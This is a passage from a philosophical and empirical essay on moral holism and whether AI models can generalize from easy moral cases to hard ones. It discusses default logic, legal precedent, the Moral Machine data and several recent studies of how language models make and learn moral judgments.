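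The fullest account of exceptions is the one by Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*. When a fact is a reason, he argues, there is generally something that explains why it is a reason, which he calls its normative basis. He uses two simplified theories about lying as examples. On one theory, lying counts against an act because it weakens a valuable social practice of trusting what people say. On the other, it counts because the listener is owed the truth. Either way, the principle has the same form:

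The fact that an act is a lie is a reason against it, provided the act has the property that explains why lying counts against an act in the cases where it does.

An exception is permissible when that property is missing. The trust theory can excuse lies in the game Diplomacy because they do little harm to trust outside it, and the entitlement theory can excuse them because the players agreed to be deceived. Both theories can also excuse lying to a government death squad that is looking for your daughter, the first because a practice that forced you to help the squad would hardly be valuable, and the second because the squad has no right to know where she is.

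The principle remains the same however common the exceptions are. Väyrynen borrows the example of a violent world like that of the *Mad Max* films, where most killings are in necessary self-defence. If those killings lack whatever makes killing wrong, they are exceptions, and the principle explains both why they are permissible and why the remaining killings aren't. So a learner who has grasped what makes killing wrong can apply the principle even in a world where most killings are exceptions, which a learner who knows only how often killing is wrong can't do.

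Critics doubt that a single basis is always available. Suppose some promises bind because it is irrational to abandon a commitment for no good reason, and others because the person promised something has a right to it. Väyrynen answers that "promises ought to be kept" in that case expresses two principles, each with its own basis. This preserves the theory but gives the learner more to learn. Hooker reports that Price is sceptical for another reason. Price says that certain rules and values "stand firm" for us, and he doubts that we can find a basis for them of which we are more certain. Where these rules and values conflict, he suggests, there may be no correct answer.

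### How a new fact cancels a conclusion

In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning it can, as Väyrynen illustrates with a bird called Tweety. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion but still accept that birds fly. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

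In 1980, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed representing it with default rules, which allow a conclusion unless something blocks it. Väyrynen objects that a rule of inference can't be true or false, whereas "birds fly" seems to be true, but the rules are still a convenient way to set out the reasoning. John Horty adapted them to reasons for action. A default has a premise and a conclusion, and some defaults have priority over others. There can also be defaults about defaults, which take another default out of consideration. Three are enough to show how this works with promises:

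D1: You promised to do something → do it.

D2: The promise was extracted by a threat → set D1 aside.

D3: The threat was a justified way of preventing a serious wrong → set D2 aside.

If the only fact is that Anna promised Ben the van, D1 applies and we conclude that she should hand it over. If Ben also threatened her, D2 applies and sets D1 aside, so that conclusion no longer follows. Nor does it follow that she should keep the van, since a cancelled promise is no reason either way.

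D3 covers an exception to the exception. In Väyrynen's example, someone planning to invade another country promises, under threat of force, not to do so. It seems permissible to extract such a promise, and the threat need not stop it from being binding. Here D3 sets D2 aside, so D1 applies again and the would-be invader should keep the promise.

Priorities deal with outweighing. Suppose another default, which has priority over D1, says to drive a badly injured person to hospital. If Anna needs the van for that, she should use it, but her promise is still a reason because D1 has not been set aside. Horty treats a reason as the premise of a default that applies and that nothing has set aside. A promise can therefore be a reason in one case and not in another, as holism requires, even though both results follow from a short list of rules. Like McKeever and Ridge, he concludes that holism doesn't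 rule out principles.

Defaults also change the picture behind premise 3. A learner gets the rule D1 from Anna's first case, and the treatment of her second case uses the same rule unaltered. The learner only has to add D2, which they can learn from a clear case of extortion.

Two things can still go wrong. A reasoner that has D1 but not D2 will conclude that Anna should hand over the van, and nothing in the derivation will mark that conclusion as doubtful. The rules may also conflict. Suppose there is a default to help people who have innocently relied on you, as Clara has, and another to avoid serious inconvenience to yourself. They support opposite conclusions, and if neither has priority, default logic doesn't choose between them. Choosing requires a ranking, which can't be learned from clear cases in which only one of the two defaults applies.

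### Settled cases as precedents

Courts have long learned from decided cases without a complete set of rules. A court that follows precedent must decide like cases alike, but few cases are exactly alike. One relatively safe inference is that if the plaintiff won an earlier case, a plaintiff whose side is at least as strong should win a new one. Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*.

Researchers on law and artificial intelligence make the idea exact by describing cases with factors, each of which favors one side. In a dispute over a trade secret, for example, a company's efforts to protect the secret favor the company, and its having told outsiders favors the defendant. Let P be the factors for the winner of the settled case and D the factors for the loser. The settled case binds a new one if

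the new case has every factor in P, and

the new case has no factor for the losing side that is not in D.

Horty also developed a version in which the court gives a reason. If the court rules that some of the factors in P were enough to outweigh D, the new case needs only those factors from P.

Suppose three factors can favor lending a van (a promise, someone's reliance, the borrower's need) and three can count against it (inconvenience, poor insurance, the owner's own need). These give 64 possible cases. The table shows how many of them a single decision in favor of lending would settle, including the decided case.

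| Factors for lending | Factors against | Reason given | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, reliance | Inconvenience, owner's need | Both factors | 8 |
| Promise, reliance | Inconvenience, owner's need | The promise alone | 16 |
| Promise | None | The promise alone | 4 |

The last row is an easy case, like Anna's first. It settles only cases with no opposing reasons, so it doesn't help with any conflict. The hard decision in the other rows settles many cases, most of them easier. Strict precedent therefore carries over mainly from hard cases to easy ones, which is the opposite of what a developer wants. The second row also shows the value of including reasons in labels, since naming the promise as sufficient doubles the number of cases the decision settles.

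Even this limited inference requires each factor to always count for the same side. Suppose it is settled that Anna should lend Ben the van because she promised to, despite some inconvenience. A new case has the same promise and inconvenience, and Ben would also enjoy driving the van. If enjoyment counts in favor of lending, the reasons for lending are stronger in the new case, so Anna should lend the van there too. But if Ben would enjoy the drive because he likes frightening cyclists, his enjoyment counts against lending, and the settled case no longer determines what Anna should do.

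The inference can fail even when no factor changes sides. In Keeling's proof, the two reasons not to go running are heat and rain. If heat alone has been enough to keep a runner at home, heat and rain together should be more than enough, but the rain may cool her enough to go. The inference requires that adding a factor for one side never weakens that side, whatever else is present. Omitting the relevant circumstance from the list of factors is a worse problem. If "obtained by threat" isn't on the list, the extorted promise looks exactly like an ordinary one, and an earlier decision about promises will seem binding.

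In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms in this way. People decide particular cases as they come up, keeping each decision consistent with earlier ones, and the decisions gradually settle more of the norms, so nobody has to write them in advance. One of their examples is a robot that minds children. The proposal suits domains where people can decide individual cases but couldn't list the principles. It still assumes that factors have fixed sides, so the people who choose the factors must build any reversal into their descriptions. People must also decide the difficult cases, where the settled ones don't bind.

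### An early experiment with neural networks

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how moral learning could proceed without principles. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. Each of his cases was a short description, in a fixed format, of one person killing another or letting him die. It included a motive, such as self-defence or money, and sometimes a consequence, such as saving innocent people.

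Guarini trained a small recurrent network, which takes in the elements of a case one at a time, to classify cases as acceptable or unacceptable. He gave it no moral principles. Training adjusted the strengths of its connections until its outputs matched his labels. He then tested it on cases that weren't in the training set, and its classifications matched his own often enough that he concluded some non-trivial moral classification may be possible without consulting or executing explicit principles.

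Guarini was less optimistic about reclassification. People sometimes revise a judgment because it conflicts with their judgments about similar cases. They look for a case that differs in one respect, ask whether the difference matters, and change one of the verdicts. Guarini argued that principles best explain this process. His network could learn a new label, but it had no process for finding a conflict between two labels and deciding which to change.

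The experiment is weak evidence about holism, because Guarini chose the features, wrote the labels, and used a vocabulary so small that a person could have looked for a rule in the results. It also does not refute Jackson, Pettit and Smith. A trained network computes its answers from a finite set of numbers, so it implements a function from descriptions to verdicts, whether or not anyone can put that function into words. If the network succeeds on new cases, they can say that it has learned the pattern. For the question about training, a more important limitation is that the test cases recombined elements already present in the training cases. The experiment did not test how the network would handle a motive missing from its training.

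### What the easy cases have to include

Of these accounts, defaults with exceptions give the most definite answer to premise 4. A learner can carry over the usual reasons and the conditions that cancel them, and neither has to make a fixed contribution to the verdict. Both can come from easy cases, since nearly everyone agrees about a bluff at poker, a book borrowed from a thief, and a promise extracted at knifepoint when nobody else is affected. But annotators asked for obvious examples of wrongdoing have little reason to think of such cases, so a collection of clear cases may contain only ordinary promises, lies and debts.

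Seeing each cancelling condition in enough different forms matters more than seeing it often. If someone waves a weapon in every example of a coerced promise, a learner may conclude that weapons cancel promises, and miss Ben's threat to the shop window. Clear examples involving blackmail or a threat to a relative would make that mistake less likely. Examples where a weapon is present but irrelevant would also help, such as a promise made to a friend who happens to be cleaning a shotgun.

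Training examples also need to distinguish between theories that agree on ordinary cases, such as Väyrynen's two theories of lying. Both imply that an ordinary lie to a customer is wrong and that a bluff at cards is excusable. They differ on a lie to a dying man who lives alone, will never find out and will tell nobody. This lie does no damage to the practice of trust, but he may well be owed the truth. If the training cases include only customers and card players, both theories fit all the labels, so a model could learn either one, and testing it on more such cases wouldn't reveal which. To separate the theories, a developer has to find cases where they differ but people's judgments are still clear.

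Any collection of examples will leave out some conditions. A learner who understands why coercion cancels a promise may recognise a form of pressure that no example contains, but one who has only memorised a list of exceptions will not. Labels alone can't guarantee this understanding, though labels that state reasons make it more likely.

In Anna's second case, clear examples of extortion could teach a learner that Ben can't hold her to the promise. Those examples don't cover Clara, who relied on it in good faith, but other clear cases might. Suppose a swindler posing as a hotel clerk takes a booking, and the guest arrives at midnight to find no room. Most people would probably agree that the hotel doesn't owe her a free night but should help her find a bed. A learner with both kinds of example could see that Anna owes Ben nothing and that Clara's predicament still counts. The learner would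 still have to weigh how much trouble Anna should take for Clara.

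## Experiments on context and transfer in moral judgment

If the features of moral cases often change one another's force, a model that gives each feature one fixed weight should predict people's judgments badly. The Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, makes it possible to test this. It collected about forty million decisions from people in more than two hundred countries about which of two groups a self-driving car should hit when it couldn't avoid both. The groups were drawn from twenty types of character, including girls, old women, female doctors, criminals and dogs. The dilemmas also varied in whether the car had to swerve to save a group and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

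### How well fixed weights predict people's choices

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. They began with an additive model. The value of a group is the sum of its characters' weights, minus a penalty if saving the group means swerving and another if its members are crossing illegally. If L and R are the values of the left and right groups, then

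P(a person saves the left group) = 1 / (1 + e^(R − L))

An earlier model of the same experiment, by Kim and colleagues, was also additive. According to *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, it weighted general features, such as being male, young or a doctor, and the weights could differ from person to person.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network that could combine the same information in any way. Where its predictions differed most from those of the additive model, they looked for a factor missing from the additive model and added it. They tested all the models on dilemmas that were not in the training data.

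| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Both (the additive model) | 75.6% |
| Additive model plus contrasts between groups, such as humans against animals | 76.4% |
| The same plus combinations of two or three factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

The ceiling is the accuracy of predicting, for each dilemma, whatever most people chose. It is well below 100 percent because people disagree, and somewhat too high because the majority choices come from the same answers being predicted. The contrasts between groups are already interactions, since whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on who is in both groups. Interactions of every kind therefore added a total of 1.2 points to an additive model with only 22 weights, and a network with more than 3,000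 adjustable parameters gave no further improvement.

This average hides some large errors. In one dilemma, the car could hit a person who was crossing illegally or swerve and hit an animal that was crossing legally. The additive model predicted that about 70 percent of people would let the car hit the person, but only 30 percent did. The model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference between the values it gave a person and an animal. People seemed to follow a rule of putting humans before animals, regardless of the signal.

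A surprising result can also come from faulty data. The additive model's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99 percent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent made that choice. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the data for this dilemma were probably faulty. Someone searching the dataset for striking exceptions would have found this one first and might have mistaken it for evidence of holism.

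Some interactions held up in new experiments. If weights simply add, putting the same person in both groups should not change people's choices, because her weight cancels. Agrawal and colleagues asked people to choose between saving a child and an old person, and then between the same two with an adult beside each. The answers were about the same when the child's group crossed legally or there was no signal. When the child's group crossed illegally, people were less willing to save it if it included an adult. Three of the four differences the researchers had predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they had predicted no difference showed none. One explanation is that people blame adults more than children for crossing illegally. A holist would say that the adult's presence intensifies a reason against saving the group.

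Another experiment suggests that people's judgments can vary with context even when the reasons do not. When there was no signal, people treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but they treated a man or a large person almost like an illegal crosser. The missing signal therefore counted more against some people than others. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people interpret an unclear fact to suit the choice they already favor. Hardly anyone would defend this on reflection, and a model trained to imitate these judgments would learn the bias along with the sensible view about children.

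Fixed weights predict choices in the Moral Machine fairly well, but this does not show that moral reasons are additive, because the experiment gave reasons few chances to switch from counting for an action to counting against it. A child's presence in a group was never going to count against saving it, and none of the dilemmas included a promise, a threat or a lie. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a study of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, has a similar limit. Participants were more willing to cause a death if the harm was impersonal, if it saved their own lives, if the victim would have died anyway, or if the death was a side effect. Each of these circumstances shifted judgments in a consistent direction, which is compatible with atomism.

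### How context shifts the judgments of language models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a comparable study of 22 language models. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then used a language model to write up to three variations of each dilemma and checked them by hand. One variation spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Another describes the victims' suffering vividly. The third makes the people affected close relations, so the hostages become "your family".

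Each model answered every version 60 times, with three wordings of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination. Sensitivity is the change in how often the model breaks the rule between versions. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers about strangers and in 18 of 60 about its family, the change is 10 percentage points.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them broke it more often when the context changed, typically by 5 to 15 points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect. Models that kept firmly to the rules shifted about as much as those that broke them readily, so following the rules in plain cases did not make a model less sensitive to context. These are averages over many dilemmas, so they do not show that a family tie has the same effect in each one.

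Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Their judgments shifted by 12.2 points on average when the victims were close to them, by 10.5 when the description was vivid, and by 8.3 when it spelled out the benefits. Most of the models showed the opposite pattern and shifted most when the benefits were spelled out.

The researchers then measured how often each model gave the same kind of answer as the people surveyed (break the rule, keep it, or divided) to the original dilemmas. They also used a correlation across the dilemmas to test whether the variations that shifted people's judgments most also shifted the model's most. Of the models they list, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, and its correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, agreed on only 35 percent but had correlations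 of 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for vivid descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50 percent, and its correlation for close relations was only 0.09.

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreeing with people on plain cases does not lead models to agree with them on how context should shift a judgment. This is plausible, but the survey is small. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only three of the 18 they list for the best-matching models do. If the participants were divided evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 people judged each version. The biggest average shift was 12 points, and two groups of that size often differ by that much by chance. Some of the mismatch between models and people may therefore be noise in the survey.

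The study bears only indirectly on the argument from holism. Sauter and Schirmer didn't train any models on easy cases, so their results concern how sensitive existing models already are. Their variations also make an existing consideration weightier or more noticeable, rather than cancel or reverse a reason, as Ben's threat may. Studying that kind of change would require pairs of cases in which a feature counts in favor of an act in one and counts against it, or is irrelevant, in the other.

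Sauter and Schirmer changed one thing at a time, so they could not test whether a family tie counts for less when the benefits are large. They also included no irrelevant changes, such as a different day of the week, so they could not rule out that a model breaks rules more often simply because the longer text gives it more material to justify doing so.

They did find a way to adjust the sensitivity. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared the internal activity for each original dilemma with the activity for its variation, and averaged the differences into one direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity as it answered increased the shift, and subtracting it could remove or reverse the shift. The model's scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points. A developer could use this method to make a legal assistant stricter than a personal one, but would still have to decide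 how much sensitivity is right for each.

### Eliciting moral judgments without labels

Earlier experiments in science and mathematics left open whether easy examples teach a model how to combine steps or mainly elicit what it already knows. If easy moral examples mainly elicit existing knowledge, a pretrained model should be able to judge many moral cases well without any moral labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using two collections of moral judgments. The Commonsense Norm Bank contains the crowdsourced judgments behind the Delphi model, and ETHICS has more than 130,000 short scenarios, some grouped under moral theories such as utilitarianism.

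Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has the model label the cases itself and then searches for the set of labels that fits together best. It starts with a few random labels, proposes a label for another case or a change to an old one, and usually keeps the change if the score improves:

score = total log-probability of each label, given its case and all the other labelled cases, minus a penalty for contradictions

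If the model has labelled stealing a wallet and stealing a bicycle as wrong, then labelling stealing a camera as acceptable lowers the score, because that label is hard to predict from the others. Calling A better than B and B better than A is a contradiction.

All four models agreed with the human labels on at least 81 percent of a sample of 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, which matched or beat the versions that developers had trained to be chatbots. The smallest Llama model had done barely better than chance when the researchers simply asked it. On everyday moral judgments from ETHICS, its accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent, and a Mistral model's rose from 67 to 96 percent.

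These results count against premise 4 of the argument from holism. The method supplies no new moral information, so the judgments must have come from pretraining and not from parts learned in easy cases. But pretraining may have included the test, since ETHICS was published years before the models in this experiment. Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on widely available ethical benchmarks, and 66 of the 69 evaluations they surveyed use fixed sets of cases.

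The cases were also easy, because ETHICS includes only items on which annotators largely agreed (four out of five, for example). Anna's first case could have been in the dataset, but her second would probably have been excluded as ambiguous. High accuracy on ETHICS therefore shows only that the model can identify the common opinion when there is one.

The method did least well on the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, where the model has to judge which of two events is more pleasant. For example, it might compare an afternoon of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle with one that tires him out enough to nap without whining. The small Llama model went from 52 to 60 percent and the large one from 76 to 82 percent. Pleasure plainly counts in favor of both events, so the difficulty is in comparing amounts. This is only one dataset, and short descriptions leave room for guesswork, but the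 result suggests that judging which side is stronger is harder to elicit than judging whether something is wrong.

Alizadeh and colleagues then trained each model on labels it had produced itself. On the Norm Bank, the trained models did slightly better than those labels. Weak-to-strong training depends on a similar effect, but its labels come from a weaker model. Because the researchers measured the gain against annotators' answers, the result can't show whether a model would improve on annotators in cases that annotators find hard.

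### What training on moral labels teaches

Delphi's developers built some of the Norm Bank's training items by joining an act to a context that might affect how the act is judged. These items are more like short multi-step problems than single-step ones, and they give a learner some chance to find out that an act's usual label can change. But as Alizadeh and colleagues point out, the labels still record what the annotators thought. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* reports a related criticism by Talat and colleagues, who objected that Delphi's developers wanted to teach it what people ought to do but trained it on what people believe.

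The same paper has more direct evidence on transfer, from training BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort situations by the kind of moral norm they involve. Two of the situations are kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother. They have few words or events in common, but the annotators assigned both to the same category, the subversion of authority. A model that relies on similarity of meaning will have trouble grouping them together.

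BERT learned its training cases well but did much worse on new ones. The researchers then increased the number of training cases from 1,000 to 210,000 and reduced the task to two categories. Accuracy on new cases did not improve on one dataset and improved only slightly on the other. On a comparison task, judging whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy rose steadily towards 100 percent. The researchers attribute the poor results on moral cases to what they call the pragmatic dilemma, a gap between the patterns of word use that models learn and the social understanding that morality requires.

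A less interesting explanation for the plateau is that annotators disagree about which norm a situation involves. If so, no amount of training data will bring accuracy close to 100 percent, because some of the test labels are a matter of chance. This problem is much smaller for film reviews. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations without measuring how often annotators agree.

The researchers also examined two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after training them to give short judgments. They compared each model's internal representation of each new case with its representations of a sample of training cases. In at least 97 percent of new cases, the model was more likely to give the judgments paired with the more similar training cases than those paired with the less similar ones. They conclude that a model generalizes well only to cases that resemble the ones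 it has learned.

Relying on resemblance can be reasonable if the similarities matter morally, but there is some evidence that for these models they often did not. The researchers found the ten training cases that most supported each new judgment and checked how many involved the same kind of norm. In three of four comparisons, training the model to name the norm before answering left this proportion about the same.

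Naming the norm did improve the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap between the model's judgments and the human ones rose from 0.23 to 0.46 on one dataset and from 0.07 to 0.31 on a second. This modestly supports including reasons as well as verdicts in labels, although word overlap is a crude measure of moral agreement. Asking for a rule of thumb before the judgment did not help on the second dataset.

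None of these experiments tested easy-to-hard generalization. The training and test cases came from the same collections, and the researchers kept only situations that involve a single moral norm. If similarity limits transfer even between such cases, it would probably limit transfer more when a case has several considerations that affect each other.

### Grading the reasoning

Since contested cases have no agreed verdict, some researchers assess a model's reasoning about them rather than its verdict. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with a checklist for each. In one scenario, a person wonders whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked out of affection. In others, an AI system must itself decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

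The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. For each scenario, one recruit wrote at least 20 criteria for judging reasoning about that particular case, and another reviewed the list. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention someone the decision affects, or to explain how two considerations bear on each other. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things that good reasoning should avoid. A language model checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets.

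The criteria suit a holist because each set applies to only one case, so honesty need not matter in the same way in the next scenario. They also allow different verdicts, and the researchers tested whether they treat opposite verdicts fairly. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and another group wrote good arguments for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce. Arguments that the experts had deliberately made worse scored lower. So the checklists can be used to identify poor reasoning without obviously favoring one side, though a test with 30 scenarios would miss a small bias.

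The models in the study, which developers have since replaced, met 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 percent of those about integrating different considerations. The second figure is more relevant to Anna's van, where the question is how the threat, the promise and Clara's reliance affect one another. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a model can often satisfy a criterion about avoiding something by saying very little.

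The researchers also compared the models' scores with their results in competition mathematics, programming, a broad test of expert knowledge and a measure of user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, and the researchers conclude that these benchmarks can't predict moral reasoning. If this is right, training on verifiable tasks will not produce good moral reasoning as a side effect. But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link.

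The scores also depend on what the researchers graded, which was mainly the reasoning that models write before their final answers. For some commercial models, only a summary of this reasoning is available, and it can omit considerations that the model took into account. Within several families, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones, and the researchers suggest that this is because smaller models write out more steps. When they adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. It is therefore hard to tell how much the scores reflect judgment rather than how fully models write out their reasoning.

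### Training on dilemmas with stipulated values

Training a model on contested cases requires some signal of success, and reinforcement learning can use a reward in place of the missing answer key. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition* describes a moral reward that Tennant and colleagues based on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. A program can score the moves, but only by the moral rule the designer put into the reward.

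In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), including the philosopher Peter Railton, paired each dilemma with a description of someone's values and asked what that person would think. In one example, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down 25 trees, and the fire chief took some of the wood for himself. The question is whether a character who cares deeply about ethical conduct in public service, but also about forgiving honest mistakes, would find it acceptable to punish the chief. The correct answer is that it is ambiguous, because the character's values conflict. A character who cared only about ethical conduct would say yes.

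The researchers had a language model write 500 dilemmas in each of six languages, with five characters per dilemma. The characters' values determined whether the label was "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", so the data needed no human annotation. The model being trained chose the most relevant moral ideas from a list of 37, such as responsibility or the balance of harm and benefit, and then reasoned to an answer. The researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the right label and trained the model on it. This method is simpler than full reinforcement learning, but like it, strengthens whatever led to the right label.

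They then tested three small models on other collections of moral cases. One collection is about whether it is acceptable to break a rule in unusual circumstances. With all the languages combined, the models' average scores on it rose by 3 to 5 points, for example from 63.0 to 68.1 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Some of this gain came from the list of ideas, because the same model reached 67.1 with the list and no training. The list alone did not help the 8-billion-parameter version, whose gain came from training.

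Although this is an example of transfer between moral datasets, one model's score fell from 40.0 to 35.0 on a collection that includes ambiguous cases, because after training it was more inclined to give a clear yes or no. The training data contained equal numbers of "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" labels, so balancing the labels did not guarantee that the model would recognise ambiguity elsewhere.

The method works because someone else has already decided how much each value matters. In the driver's case, a character who "puts promises above everything" would leave her frightened neighbour on the stairs, and one who "cannot bear to abandon anyone in distress" would stay. A model that gets both right can apply priorities it has been given, which is useful. But it hasn't shown that it can choose between those priorities, and people who ask for advice often want help with that choice.

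### Testing transfer without an answer key

Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' opinions or experts' answers. Only 28 tested whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Snoswell and colleagues recommend putting more weight on consistency and on whether a verdict is reasonable, though each of these substitutes for an answer key depends on its own assumption.

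| Substitute | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Agreement with most people | The majority is usually right, even about cases it finds difficult. |
| Matching the way context shifts people's judgments | The shifts follow reasons and not biases. |
| Coherence among the model's own labels | The most coherent set of judgments is also the most accurate. |
| Consistency when an irrelevant detail changes | The tester knows which details are irrelevant. |
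| Experts' criteria for good reasoning | Reasoning that meets the criteria tends to reach good verdicts. |
| Verdicts that follow from stipulated values | Applying given priorities is the same skill as finding the right ones. |

Consistency looks like the safest of these tests, because a model that changes its verdict for no reason has certainly made a mistake in one case or the other. Alizadeh and colleagues tested consistency by combining 38 statements about human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as nationalities and religions, and checking whether the models affirmed the same rights for everyone. The chatbots failed on about 10 percent of the statements, and the labels from the coherence method failed on 4 percent. But if the right answer to every statement is "true", the coherence method has an advantage that has little to do with fairness, because it rewards labels for being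 easy to predict from one another.

Holism makes consistency harder to test outside such special cases. If almost any detail can matter in some context, a tester can't draw up a general list of irrelevant ones. Changing Ben's name shouldn't affect whether Anna owes him the van. Changing the day from Saturday to Sunday shouldn't either, unless Anna needs the van on Sundays. The tester has to judge each case before deciding what counts as an inconsistency, and in contested cases testers will disagree about that too.

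Another approach is to withhold cases that people find easy but that differ in structure from the training cases. Suppose a developer collects clear cases of ordinary promises, promises obtained by threat and promises obtained by fraud. She trains a model on the first two kinds and tests it on fraud cases. For comparison, she also tests the model before this training and tests a copy trained on all three kinds. She can then apply the calculation that Hase and colleagues used for science questions. If the scores are 70 percent before training, 82 percent after training without fraud cases and 90 percent after training with them, then training without them produced 12 of the 20 points of improvement, or 60 percent.

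The score on fraud cases could also fall, say to 55 percent, which would mean that training had taught the model to treat promises as binding in cases where it had previously judged correctly that they were not. A pessimist who relies on holism should expect a loss like this one, or little gain. If training mainly elicits an understanding of promises from pretraining, the score should rise even though no example mentions fraud. The experiment could therefore count against premise 4. The same design can test combinations of features. The developer could train on clear cases of threats and clear cases of innocent third parties, then test on cases that contain both but where people still agree, such as a small and easy favor for someone in Clara's position.

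This design needs no answer to any contested question, but it can show what happens in contested cases only if they resemble the withheld ones. It is reasonable to hope they do when a case is hard because it is unclear whether a reason still counts, but much less reasonable when the difficulty is in weighing reasons. In the example based on Ross's promise, annotators disagree only when the extra good is between 50 and 5,000 units. A developer could train on cases below 10 and above 20,000 and test on the agreed cases nearer the middle, but a model could pass that test with its threshold anywhere in the disputed range.
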